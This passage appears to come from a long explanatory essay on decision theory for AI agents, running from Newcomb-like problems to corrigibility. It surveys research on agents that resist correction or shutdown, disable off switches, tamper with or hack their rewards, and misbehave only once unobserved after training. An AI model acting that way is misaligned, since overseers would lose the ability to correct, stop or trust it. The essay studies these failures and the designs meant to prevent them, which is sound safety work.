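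A second problem is that the earlier self may not have known enough. MIRI acknowledges in its essay that updateless theory makes sense only if that self could foresee every situation the agent might meet. An ideal reasoner could start with a probability for everything that might happen, but a real agent thinks of new possibilities as it goes along, so its earlier self can't have settled what to do about all of them. The agent could adopt a general rule to do whatever it would have been good to commit to, but it would then have to decide which earlier self to consult and how much that self should be assumed to have known.

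What counts as running the same procedure is also unclear. An exact copy of a program is an easy case, but a human driver who judges a hitchhiker by her face isn't running her decision procedure in any obvious sense. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent's control over imperfect models of itself should shrink quickly as the models become less like it, but nobody has a formula for this. The theory also requires working out what would follow if a fixed program produced an output that it doesn't produce, which is the difficulty behind the five-and-ten problem.

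Trial and error doesn't settle these questions either, because an action taken at random can have different consequences from the same action taken as a policy. In an example from the same essay, an agent that learns partly by acting at random applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. If the agent steals something at random, the interviewer couldn't have predicted the theft, so stealing appears beneficial. But if the agent concludes that it should steal regularly, the interviewer will see this in its code and won't hire it.

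### Two evidential theories and one causal theory

Newcomb's problem involves a single choice. When Everitt and colleagues extended the theories to agents that act many times, they found that evidential theory splits in two. All the versions value a policy by adding up expected rewards step by step, but they predict the next observation differently:

- **Action-evidential:** P(next observation | history, next action)
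- **Policy-evidential:** P(next observation | history, next action, later actions under the policy)
- **Causal:** P(next observation | history, do(next action))

The action-evidential agent treats only its next action as evidence. The policy-evidential agent also treats everything it would do later as evidence, including what it would do in situations that may never arise.

Causal decision theory doesn't split in this way. Intervening on a later action provides no evidence about anything earlier, and its effects come after the next observation. Everitt and colleagues proved that a causal agent therefore makes the same prediction whether it intervenes on one action or on its whole policy.

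In their main example, the kitten story also includes a doctor, who removes the parasite for a fee of 4. Among agents that skip the doctor, healthy ones always meet a kitten and infected ones meet one only a fifth of the time. Both kinds of evidential agent would leave a kitten alone, so each compares seeing the doctor, worth −4, with skipping the doctor and leaving any kitten alone.

For the action-evidential agent, skipping the doctor isn't evidence of anything. It has a 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 chance of being infected and meeting no kitten, which is worth −10. Otherwise it meets a kitten and leaves it alone, and its chance of infection is then only 1 in 21:

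0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21) ≈ −4.29

This is worse than −4, so it sees the doctor.

The policy-evidential agent has already taken its restraint as a sign of good health. This lowers its chance of being infected and meeting no kitten from 0.4 to 10/31, or about 0.32:

10/31 × (−10) + 21/31 × (−10/21) ≈ −3.55

It therefore skips the doctor, because it takes how it would treat a kitten as evidence of good health, even though it may never meet one. A causal agent would pet any kitten it met, so it values skipping the doctor at −5 + 0.6 = −4.4 and pays the fee.

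The figure of −3.55 depends on the model's odd requirement that an agent that meets no kitten still take a second action, which has no effect and matches the plan only half the time. Infected agents are the ones that meet no kitten, so they match the plan less often, and matching it is treated as evidence of health. Without the empty action, skipping the doctor would be worth about −5.12, and the policy-evidential agent would pay the fee too. The general point holds without this action, however, because only 20% of agents that would leave a kitten alone if they met one are infected. An agent that conditioned directly on being of this kind would value skipping the doctor at −2.

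Unlike updateless theory, policy-evidential theory doesn't bind the agent to its policy. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem can look inside the opaque box before choosing. A policy of looking and then taking one box has a policy-evidential value of 990,000. But an agent that sees the million prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 and takes both boxes. Everitt and colleagues allow only policies that the agent will still want to follow later, which rules this one out. Both evidential agents therefore refuse to look, although looking is free. An updateless agent could look, see the million and still take one box.

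Causal theory has a different weakness. Its advice depends on which uncertainties the person describing the problem treats as hidden facts and which as chance events yet to happen. Redescribing the hidden facts as chance events can make a causal agent behave like an action-evidential one, even when every observable probability stays the same. Everitt and colleagues leave open how to choose the right description.

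### The absent-minded driver

An agent can face a similar problem without a predictor if it has to make the same decision twice without knowing which time it is. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) imagine a man in a bar planning his drive home. The first exit from the highway leads to a dangerous area, worth 0. The second leads home, worth 4. If he misses both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and he won't remember whether he has already passed one.

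He can't plan to do different things at the two exits, so always leaving brings 0 and always driving on brings 1. He does better by choosing at random. If he drives on with probability p each time, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p²:

Value of the plan = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3.

Now he reaches an exit. Under this plan he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two thirds of the time, so his probability that this is the first is 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5. Suppose he reconsiders on the choice view, as if he could now reset p for this exit and any later one:

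3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p)

The first part is the value of p if he is at the first exit, and the second part is its value if he is at the second. The total is highest at p = 1/3, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 at p = 2/3. So he wants to change his plan, even though he knew all along that he would reach an exit. But if he drives on with probability 1/3 at every exit, he gets only 1 on average.

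On the prediction view, he chooses only what to do at this exit and forecasts that he will drive on with probability 2/3 at the other. If this is the first exit, driving on is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2:

Drive on now: 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

Leave now: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6

Driving on and leaving look equally good to him, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. He has no reason to keep to it either, since any other p would look just as good at that moment. But no other forecast would be stable. If he expected to drive on less than two thirds of the time, driving on now would look better, and if he expected to drive on more often, leaving would look better.

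Piccione and Rubinstein called this a paradox, and several game theorists replied. Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry argued in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that there is no inconsistency. They said the driver can decide only what to do at the exit where he is, so he should treat his action at the other exit as fixed. They repeated in *The Forgetful Passenger* that if he does this, the decision that is best when planning is also best on the road.

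Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, were not persuaded. They asked why the driver should think that changing his mind at one exit is no evidence about what he does at the other, where his situation is exactly the same. This resembles the evidential argument for taking one box, with the driver at the other exit in place of the predictor.

If he assumes that both acts change together, he also has to revise his estimate of where he is, because that estimate depends on p. The only plan he would then keep after reconsidering it is to drive on with probability 4/9.

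| How he decides | Chance of driving on | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a plan in the bar and keeps it | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Chooses this act and forecasts the other | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Re-chooses both acts, using the old estimate of where he is | 1/3 | 1.00 |
| Re-chooses both acts until the plan confirms itself | 4/9 | 1.19 |

Piccione and Rubinstein conclude that the usual model of a decision doesn't specify what the driver controls, so several answers are reasonable. Planning in advance or forecasting the other act does best in the table for a designer who cares only about the average result. The example also applies beyond forgetful people. Piccione and Rubinstein mention an organisation that has to give one simple instruction to many employees who can't communicate.

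### Agents that count themselves as part of the world

An agent may also have to deal with other agents that reason as it does. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, a program plays one round of a game against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A program gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so a causal agent and its copy both defect.

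*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of agents that can cooperate here because they predict their own actions. Whereas Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about its own policy separate from its beliefs about the environment, these agents have a single set of beliefs about whole "universes", each of which includes the agent and its environment. When such an agent considers an action, it updates its beliefs about which universe it is in. If many of the likely universes contain another agent like itself, its own cooperation is evidence that the other will cooperate.

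Let c be the agent's probability that the other player is a copy. A copy does whatever the agent does, so with these payoffs, cooperating against a copy brings 1 more than defecting. Against an unrelated player, cooperating brings 1 less. The expected gain from cooperating over defecting is c − (1 − c), or 2c − 1, so the agent cooperates if c is more than one half.

Meulemans and colleagues apply this to two identical agents that play round after round, each caring only about the current round. The agents don't know that they are identical, so they may defect at first, but they keep making the same moves, which is evidence that they are copies. Suppose that each starts with a 10% probability of facing a copy, and that 5% of the policies it considers possible would keep defecting forever against a player who defects. As the rounds pass, each agent rules out most of the other policies, and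 c, its probability of facing a copy, eventually rises above one half. Both agents then cooperate from that point on. If the 5% figure stays the same, any starting probability above about 4.8% eventually leads to cooperation, and below that they defect forever.

The starting probability therefore determines the outcome. Meulemans and colleagues argue that it should be fairly high because a universe with two copies of one program takes less information to describe than one with two different programs. An agent that favours simple explanations will give the simpler universe more weight.

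The standard solution concept in game theory is the Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is never a Nash equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues propose two alternatives:

- **Subjective embedded equilibrium:** each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs.
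- **Embedded equilibrium:** each policy is best according to a shared account of how the agents' policies depend on one another, which settles what would happen if one of them acted differently.

Mutual cooperation between twins can be an equilibrium of both kinds. Meulemans and colleagues proved that their agents converge to a subjective embedded equilibrium in repeated games, under two main assumptions. Each agent must give some probability to the true universe, including a correct description of itself and the other agents. It must also give some probability to taking each action, because it can't work out what an action would be evidence of if it is certain it won't take it. The first assumption is difficult to satisfy because each agent's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the others, whose behaviour depends on their beliefs about it. Meulemans and colleagues devote much of their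 work to constructing a set of universes that satisfies this assumption, but no real computer could carry out the calculations.

The theory constrains behaviour much less when agents see only part of what happens and have to learn what brings reward. In that setting, any combination of policies that never act at random can be a subjective embedded equilibrium, given suitable beliefs. For example, an agent may believe that any change in its behaviour would be disastrous, so it never tests the belief and never sees evidence against it. Agents would have to explore to escape such beliefs.

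In these settings, an ordinary agent with separate beliefs about itself and its environment can also learn to cooperate with its twin. It comes to believe that the environment copies its moves, so its cooperation causes its twin to cooperate. This belief is false, but the agent behaves just as it would if it had the correct explanation.

Some agents, such as Self-AIXI, look only a fixed number of steps ahead and rely on self-prediction after that. The proof that Self-AIXI approaches ideal planning requires it to be "sensible off-policy", but Meulemans and colleagues report that this condition fails for agents that start with the standard preference for simple universes. Agents that look further ahead as time passes don't need the condition.

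### People and language models facing predictors

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards*, ran a version of Newcomb's problem with real money. Box A always held $1. They told participants that Box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted they would leave Box A, and nothing otherwise. They did not say how accurate the system was, and it actually made no predictions. In the first study, Box B always held $3, so people who took both boxes received $4 and people who took only Box B received $3.

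A comparison group heard that a random device had decided what to put in Box B. Across four studies with 1,305 participants, more people took one box when they believed that an AI or a human expert had predicted them:

| Study | Random device or no predictor | AI predictor | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 200 people | 26.0% | 41.0% | – |
| 2: 601 people, no conversation first | 15.3% | 45.0% | – |
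| 2: conversation with a chatbot, or trial draws from the random device | 15.3% | 42.0% | – |
| 3: 303 people, imagined everyday decisions | 10.6% | 26.7% | 36.6% |

In the first two studies combined, the AI predictor multiplied the odds of taking one box by 3.39. The chatbot in the second study asked people about their purchases and their attitude to luck, then told them it knew what they would do next. This conversation made no significant difference, so calling the predictor an AI seems to have been enough to produce the effect.

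An evidential calculation doesn't explain these choices well. With prizes of $1 and $3, taking one box has the higher expected value on this calculation only if the predictor is right more than two thirds of the time. People in the second study estimated the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average, which makes one box worth $1.86 and both worth $2.14. People who took one box also didn't rate the AI as significantly more accurate than people who took both. Naito and Shirado suggest that people who took one box treated the prediction as something their choice should be consistent with.

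In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result of each. When the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, more of them began to do so, and its apparent accuracy rose from 48.5% to 69.3% although it had learned nothing. In the last round, 30.6% still took one box. The prediction partly made itself true, as a self-fulfilling belief does, but it came from the AI rather than from the people choosing.

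Language models have a more direct reason to consider such problems, since many copies of one model can run at once. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) studies whether models cooperate when they receive a signal of how similar they are. One of its similarity measures uses multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. Some test reasoning, such as whether a person about to play Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes should wear a sleep mask. Others measure attitudes, such as whether to cooperate with an exact copy in a prisoner's dilemma.

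The similarity of two models is the share of questions on which they give the same answer. Two models that answered at random would agree about 34.1% of the time, so moderate agreement is only weak evidence that they reason alike. The correlation that matters in the twin prisoner's dilemma is also between the models' actions, not their answers to a questionnaire. Two models could both answer that copies should cooperate and still defect when they play.

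## What each view implies for accepting correction and shutdown

An agent's operators may want to change its goals or switch it off, and either would change what the agent does later. If the agent predicts its future actions, it foresees this change and has a reason to prevent it. If it treats them as choices, it plans as if it will always be in control, so it has no such reason, but it also has no reason to refuse changes that nobody should make.

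### What corrigibility requires

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction from outside. At a minimum, the agent must do four things:

- tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
- refrain from manipulating or deceiving them
- tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least report the fault
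- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it changes itself or builds other agents

Agents that maximise expected utility usually resist correction. Suppose the programmers gave an agent the utility function U by mistake, when they meant to give it U*. Even if the agent works out what they meant, switching to U* would score badly by U, so it has a reason to stop them from correcting it, for example by pretending that it already has U*.

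Making the agent unsure of its goal doesn't solve this. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that is supposed to maximise people's inner satisfaction and has to learn what satisfies them. The programmers expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. Instead, it investigates whether opiates or stimulants work better and resists anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people. A penalty for deception doesn't work well either, because the agent still gains by misleading its programmers and will look for ways the penalty doesn't cover.

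### How much shutdown should be worth

Soares and colleagues study a simple case with a shutdown button. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. When the agent chooses its first action, it predicts what it will do after a press, so it follows the prediction view. A good utility function would make the agent shut down after a press without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press. The agent should also build only agents that obey the button, and otherwise do its job well.

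An obvious design gives the agent the job's ordinary utility if nobody presses the shutdown button, and a fixed utility c for shutting down if somebody does. Choosing c is difficult. Suppose the job is worth 10 and the chance that somebody presses the button is 0.5. The agent can manipulate the programmers to lower that chance to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9, but either manipulation reduces the job's value to 9.

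| Value of c | Leave the programmers alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If c is below 7.75, the agent works to prevent anyone from pressing its button, and if c is above 10.25, it tries to get the button pressed. The second case can be dangerous too, because an agent that can't reach its own button might do harm on purpose so that somebody presses it.

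Setting c to 10, the most the job could be worth, removes both incentives. Researchers call this utility indifference. But an indifferent agent has no reason to repair the button if it breaks, because the repair would take effort and gain the agent nothing. The agent would therefore fail the third requirement for corrigibility. Soares and colleagues knew of no utility function that met all their conditions.

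Researchers are still working on corrigibility, which means keeping a system open to correction. Some now treat it as the main goal to give a system, instead of trying to encode all of human morality, because people who disagree about morality could still agree that a system should be correctable.

### Rocks, diamonds and the user

Changing an agent's goals raises the same problem as switching it off. In the rocks-and-diamonds world from *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, the agent gets a reward at every step based on what is in the goal area, and its reward function at first favours rocks. If the agent walks over the user's square, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change the function on its own, using two other squares that flip the reward for rocks or for diamonds between −1 and +1.

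A standard reinforcement learning agent maximises the reward it will receive, whatever function produces it, so it sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. Designers can remove this incentive by making the agent judge all future states by its current reward function, because flipping a reward then gains the agent nothing.

This still leaves open what the agent assumes about its later actions. There are two versions:

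- A **TI-considering** agent predicts that its later actions will follow whatever reward function it has by then. This is the prediction view.
- A **TI-ignoring** agent plans as if it could choose all its later actions now, using its present reward function. This is the choice view.

Suppose an agent earns 1 for each step a rock is in the goal area and loses 1 for each step a diamond is there. If it takes the short route to the rock, which passes over the user's square, the rock will be in the goal area for the last six steps. If it takes a longer route that avoids the user, the rock will be there for the last four. If the user corrects the agent, it will fetch a diamond instead and have it in place for the last three steps.

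| Agent | Value of the route past the user | Value of the route around the user |
|---|---|---|
| TI-considering | −3 | 4 |
| TI-ignoring | 6 | 4 |

The TI-considering agent goes around the user to keep its present goal. The TI-ignoring agent takes the shorter route, which passes the user, so it gets corrected and fetches the diamond. It doesn't seek correction, though, and if the route past the user had been the longer one, it would have gone the other way and kept collecting rocks.

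Omohundro's argument that advanced AIs will try to preserve their goals therefore applies only to agents that consider how a change to their goals would affect their later actions.

### What these results assume

A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence its reward function if that function is private and state-based. A private reward function affects the world only through what the agent does. A state-based one gives a state the same score regardless of which reward function the agent has when it reaches that state.

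The result for TI-considering agents also requires that the reward function carry no information about how the world works. Under this condition, such an agent's only possible reason to influence its reward function is to preserve it.

These assumptions can fail in practice. If other agents can read an agent's reward function, the agent may change it to convince them that it will cooperate. If the user's corrections reveal useful facts about the world, a TI-considering agent may provoke corrections to learn those facts.

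Under the causal definition used in these results, an agent has a reason to bring something about only if it can cause it and doing so would cause more reward. An evidential agent could have other motives that the diagram of causes would not show. Suppose most agents that met their users turned out to be in places with few rocks. An evidential agent might then avoid its user because a meeting would be evidence that rocks are scarce, just as it avoided petting the kitten.

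Even when all the assumptions hold, a TI-ignoring agent optimizes only for its present goal, so it may make its next goal impossible to achieve. For example, it might push the diamond into a corner on its way to a rock and be unable to get the diamond out after the correction.

An agent that tries to learn what the user really wants does better here. If it trusts the user's corrections, it goes to the user as soon as it can, and it can keep its options open until then. But its incentive to gather information may be so strong that it interrogates the user by force. It may also ignore a genuine correction if its model of the user is wrong and it judges the correction uninformative. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* suggests combining the two designs. The agent would learn the user's wishes but ignore how changes to its learning process would affect its later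 actions, so it would not resist if the user replaced a faulty process.

### Learning from interruptions

A program can also learn to avoid interruptions by trial and error, without reasoning about its goals. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that gets 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, somebody has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. Outside jobs therefore earn an average of 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners would rather it fetched boxes.

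Their remedy treats an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour instead of a feature of the world. During the interruption, a fixed rule determines the robot's actions, for example by making it stop moving. A program is safely interruptible if, after many interruptions, it still learns to act as would be best if nobody interrupted it again.

Q-learning has this property as long as the program keeps trying every action in every state, so some interruptions must fail to take effect during training, though they can become more and more reliable. Q-learning values the next state by the best action available there, so an interruption that forces a different action doesn't change the estimate.

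SARSA isn't safely interruptible, because it learns from the actions that occur. In Orseau and Armstrong's example, a program can stay where it is for a reward of 0.9 per step or follow a route that gives a reward of 1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.5, staying is worth 1.8 and the route is worth 2. But the route passes through a place where an operator may force an action that gives no reward. If this happens at least half the time, the route is worth less than 1.75, and SARSA learns to stay where nobody interrupts it.

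SARSA needs only a small change to become safely interruptible. After an interruption, the program updates its estimate with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the action the interruption forced.

Orseau and Armstrong also proved that an ideal agent that learns to act well in any deterministic world a computer could simulate can be made safely interruptible. No real computer could run this agent, but it is a counterexample to the claim that any sufficiently intelligent agent will resist being shut down.

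A safely interruptible agent acts as if it will never be interrupted again, so it has no reason to prepare even for predictable interruptions. This is a problem if, for example, operators switch a robot off at two every morning and would like it to put down what it is carrying first. Orseau and Armstrong say that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

### The off switch and the whisky

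Langlois and Everitt tested several learning algorithms in two small grid worlds. In Off-Switch, a supervisor may stop the program from moving before it reaches its goal, unless it first disables the switch. In Whisky-Gold, a bottle of whisky lies on the way to the goal. Drinking it brings a small reward but makes many of the program's later moves random, so it has trouble reaching the goal. Langlois and Everitt ran each algorithm 15 times in each world:

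| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | yes |
| SARSA, learning from its own policy's next action | no | yes |
| Ordinary SARSA | yes | no |
| Evolution strategies | yes | no |

The modified SARSA in the second row works much like Orseau and Armstrong's safe version. Late in training, it alternated in some runs between leaving the switch alone and disabling it, probably because its learning rate was fixed. Evolution strategies test whole policies and favour those that get the most reward.

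No algorithm did what its designers would want in both worlds. In each world, something makes the agent's actual move differ from the one its policy chose. Algorithms that ignore such changes leave the switch alone but drink the whisky, while those that take them into account avoid the whisky but disable the switch.

The designer can avoid this problem by treating the two cases differently. If the program records the move it intended to make while drunk, its stumbling counts as part of how the world responds. With Q-learning, the program would then learn to avoid the whisky while still ignoring the off switch. But the designer has to decide in advance which changes to the program's actions are legitimate corrections and which are damage. The method also requires the change to depend only on what the policy would do in the current state.

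Predicting interventions can also leave a program without any stable policy. Langlois and Everitt describe a program with three options. The first ends the task with a reward of 2, and the second ends it with a reward of −2. The third gives a reward of 1 and returns the program to the same choice. A supervisor replaces the third option with the second only if the program is certain to choose the third.

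With a discount factor of 0.9, the third option is worth at least 2.8 as long as the program has some chance of choosing the first. That makes the third option best, so the program moves towards choosing it every time. Once it is certain to do so, the supervisor steps in, and the third option is worth 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8. The first option is then better, so the program starts to change again. Ordinary SARSA therefore has nothing to converge to. The program is like Bob, who did the opposite of whatever the machine showed him.

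### The price of indifference

An agent that ignores how a change of goals would affect its later actions is easy to correct, but also just as easy to corrupt. Suppose an agent expects to achieve 100 units of value by its present standards, and somebody offers it 1 extra unit to accept new goals, under which its later self would achieve nothing it now values. A TI-considering agent compares 1 unit for accepting with 100 for refusing, so it refuses. A TI-ignoring agent assumes it will keep pursuing its present goals either way, so it compares 101 with 100 and accepts.

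The TI-ignoring agent would accept the same offer whether it came from its programmers or a thief, so its safety depends on other people controlling who can change it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* similarly bases the choice between the two designs on whether it is more important for the agent to protect its reward function from accidents or for the user to be able to change it.

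Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied agents that can rewrite their own goals. They compared three kinds:

| Agent | Goals it uses to judge the future | Takes into account that a change will alter its later actions | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the goals it will have then | makes no difference to the result | gives itself goals that anything satisfies |
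| Ignorant | its present goals | no | damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | its present goals | yes | resists correction |

The ignorant agent corresponds to the TI-ignoring one, and the realistic agent to the TI-considering one.

In the paper's example, a program plays chess by typing its moves. A bug lets it type a command that gives it full marks forever, whatever happens in the game. The hedonistic agent types the command. The ignorant agent doesn't care whether it types the command, because it assumes it will play just as well afterwards. The realistic agent doesn't type it, because it sees that its later self would stop trying to win.

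Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent that starts with a best policy will change itself only in ways that are harmless by its original standards. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent foresees the effects of a change and judges them by its current goals. The proof assumes that the agent knows what each change would do. It also covers only changes to the agent itself, so a realistic agent that plays chess might still tamper with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened.

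"Harmless" here means harmless as judged by the goals the agent started with. If those goals were wrong, the foresight that kept the agent from typing the command also gives it a reason to stop its designers from correcting its goals. Everitt and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. They add that a realistic agent may switch off its own learning if learning would change its goals, and may stop exploring because exploration usually lowers the result it expects.

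### Forecasting an update before accepting it

A program that learns from experience changes its future behaviour with every update. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) presents a learner that considers this change before accepting an update. The aim is to prevent reward hacking, in which a program earns a high score without doing what its designers intended.

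The learner first trains on examples that contain no hacking, which gives it a model of the reward and an estimate of long-term value. When it later receives a reward that differs enough from what this model predicts, it does the following:

1. It copies itself and trains one copy with the new experience and another without it, for the same number of steps.
2. It estimates how well each copy's policy would do, using its present reward model and value estimate.
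3. It keeps the new experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well.

This applies the realistic agent's rule to learning, since the program predicts how an update would change its behaviour and judges the result by its current values.

One test used a version of the rocks-and-diamonds world in which a switch raised the reward for a rock to 10. An ordinary learner exploited this reward. The new learner rejected experiences that would have led it to collect rocks, and kept collecting diamonds. In all seven tasks (four grid worlds and three simulated robots), it did about as well as a program trained on the true reward.

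The check had to look far enough ahead. When Opryshko and colleagues compared the policy before and after a single training step, the check didn't reliably stop the hacking, because one step hardly changes a policy. By the time the behaviour had visibly changed, the program's own estimates already favoured the new behaviour.

The check isn't always needed. In five of the seven tasks, a program that simply froze its reward model after the first stage of training did as well as one trained on the true reward. But in one grid world, where the frozen model had errors, the program without the check began to hack its reward. The check also slows training, by a factor of 1.8 to 4.2 in the robot tasks.

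Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the program's estimate of each policy's true value is never wrong by more than ε, the program will reject any update that lowers true performance by more than 2ε and will never reject one that raises it by more than 2ε.

The experiments didn't test whether the program accepts a correction from its user, and it might well refuse one. Suppose it had first learned to value rocks and the user then began to reward diamonds. The new reward would conflict with its model, so the program would forecast the effect of learning from it, find that this led to fewer rocks, and discard the correction as if it were a hack. Opryshko and colleagues warn that a badly calibrated start can entrench bad preferences. A designer could let the user's corrections skip the check, but then an attacker who could imitate the user could skip it too.

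### Lonely causal decision theory

Another approach is to make an agent ignore its influence on anybody's decisions, including its own later ones. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* calls this lonely causal decision theory. An ordinary causal agent traces all the effects of an act through a diagram of causes. The lonely version first cuts the last link in every path from the present act to another agent's decision or to one of its own later decisions. It then fills in each of those decisions with a forecast that doesn't depend on what the agent does now.

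The purpose is to prevent deception. An agent that assumes its actions won't affect people's decisions has no reason to deceive them. It also sees no point in rewriting itself to change its later decisions.

The proposal includes a case in which an agent goes through several rounds of training under an overseer, then rounds of real use without one. The agent can't tell which round it is in. Misbehaving in training earns 1 and ends the process, while misbehaving in real use earns 4. An ordinary causal agent has a reason to behave well at least some of the time, to have a chance of reaching real use. The lonely agent assumes its acts can't affect the overseer, so the training rounds make no difference to its choice. It therefore always misbehaves, and the overseer catches it during training.

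The agent's prediction of its own later actions still matters in many multi-step plans. It affects the present choice when the present act influences some result by a path that doesn't pass through another decision, and a later decision influences the same result.

The professor's review meets both conditions, because the result depends on whether she accepts and on whether she later writes. A lonely causal agent in her place would use a fixed probability p of writing and value accepting at 15p − 5, as on the prediction view. But it couldn't consider how to raise p. Setting aside Thursday morning helps the professor by changing what she decides on Thursday, and the agent's theory leaves out that effect. If p was 0.1 before the agent set aside the morning, it would still be 0.1 afterward, and the agent would decline.

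The designer's diagram determines whether the theory stops an agent from disabling its off switch. If the diagram shows a shutdown changing the agent's later decisions, the theory cuts that link and the agent sees no benefit in disabling the switch. But the diagram could show the agent still deciding after a shutdown, with the switch keeping its decisions from taking effect. Disabling the switch would then affect the result through a path that contains no decision, so the agent would have a reason to do it. In Off-Switch and Whisky-Gold, too, the outcome depended on whether the designer placed a change inside the agent or in the world.

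The theory has other drawbacks. A lonely causal agent has no reason to ask somebody to open a door, because it doesn't believe that asking would affect what the person does. If its model represents a person as a physical mechanism instead of an agent, the theory doesn't cut the link to that person's decisions, and the agent may deceive them. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* therefore suggests using such agents mainly to imitate people or other systems. It also considers letting the agent see past one decision before cutting the links, but even this brings back deception and self-modification in some of its test cases.

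### Inferring that nobody will press the button

Planning as inference can make an agent leave its off switch alone for a bad reason. Suppose a task is worth 10, there is an even chance that somebody will shut the agent down and leave it with 0, and disabling the switch subtracts 1 from the payoff. The expected value is 5 for leaving the switch alone and 9 for disabling it.

If the agent conditions on success, leaving the switch alone is worth ln(0.5 × e^10 + 0.5 × e^0), or about 9.31. Disabling the switch is worth 9, so the agent prefers to leave it alone, but only because it has in effect assumed that nobody will press the button. The preference is also weak. If both acts were equally likely beforehand and the agent draws its action from the resulting probabilities, it still disables the switch about 42% of the time. Levine's repair, which holds the world's dynamics fixed, returns the value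 of leaving the switch alone to 5. The agent then reasons correctly about luck, but it has a strong reason to disable the switch.

### Making deference part of the plan

On the commitment view, the agent's policy already determines how it will respond to an instruction. An agent whose policy is to push rocks into the goal area until time runs out will keep doing so even if the user asks for diamonds. If its policy is to push rocks unless the user asks for diamonds, it will switch when asked, even if recalculating at that point would show that rocks were better. Commitment therefore makes an agent defer more reliably or refuse more stubbornly, depending on the policy it starts with.

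Searching for the policy with the best results won't necessarily produce deference. Evolution strategies search this way, and they learned to disable the off switch. An agent that is certain it should collect rocks will also see no benefit in a policy of giving up its rocks on request.

The agent has a reason to defer if it thinks the user knows something it doesn't. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that the user wants rocks, and expects the user to state the right goal 95% of the time. Ignoring the user gives a 70% chance of pursuing the right goal, and deferring gives 95%. At the start, the agent would choose a policy of deferring and, if it is resolute, would keep to that policy later.

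A policy of deference works only if the agent interprets the user correctly. The agent that drugged people was also trying to learn what they wanted, and listening to them would not have corrected its idea of what counts as satisfaction. The policy also has to specify whose instructions count. Designers can't list every situation in advance, and if they give the agent a general rule such as "obey the operators", it has to judge for itself whether the person giving an order is an operator or a thief.

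Operators may also predict what an agent will do and run only agents that they expect to accept shutdown. An agent that wants to run then has a reason to adopt a policy of accepting it, just as Parfit's hitchhiker benefits from being someone who will pay. Once it is running, a causal agent that recalculates may find that it no longer has this reason, while a resolute or updateless agent would still shut down. But an agent that can mislead the operators about what it will do gets the same benefit without complying.

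## How predictable each kind of agent is

Operators who run only agents they expect to accept shutdown have to predict what those agents will do. An agent can be predictable in three ways: it does what it planned, it forecasts its own actions correctly, or people can forecast its actions. An agent that is predictable in one of these ways may not be predictable in the others.

### Plans, self-forecasts and outside forecasts

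The filmgoer with one coupon and four Saturdays is a simple example. The table lists each film by its value to her.

| Planner | Film she plans to see | Film she sees | Her forecast of herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive (choice view) | 13 | 8 | wrong |
| Sophisticated (prediction view) | 3 | 3 | right |
| Resolute (commitment view) | 13 | 13 | right |

The naive filmgoer is wrong about what she will do, but a friend who knows how much she favours the present can work out that she will use the coupon on the third Saturday. He will be wrong only if he believes what she tells him. Similarly, a TI-ignoring agent's plan fails when its user changes its reward function, but the user can predict this.

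The sophisticated filmgoer does what she plans, but an outsider needs to know more to predict her, because her first step depends on all her later choices. Kleinberg's sophisticated agent has a job that gets harder every day, and an outsider who is wrong about the deadline by one day will be wrong about whether the agent does the job today. The naive agent waits in both cases.

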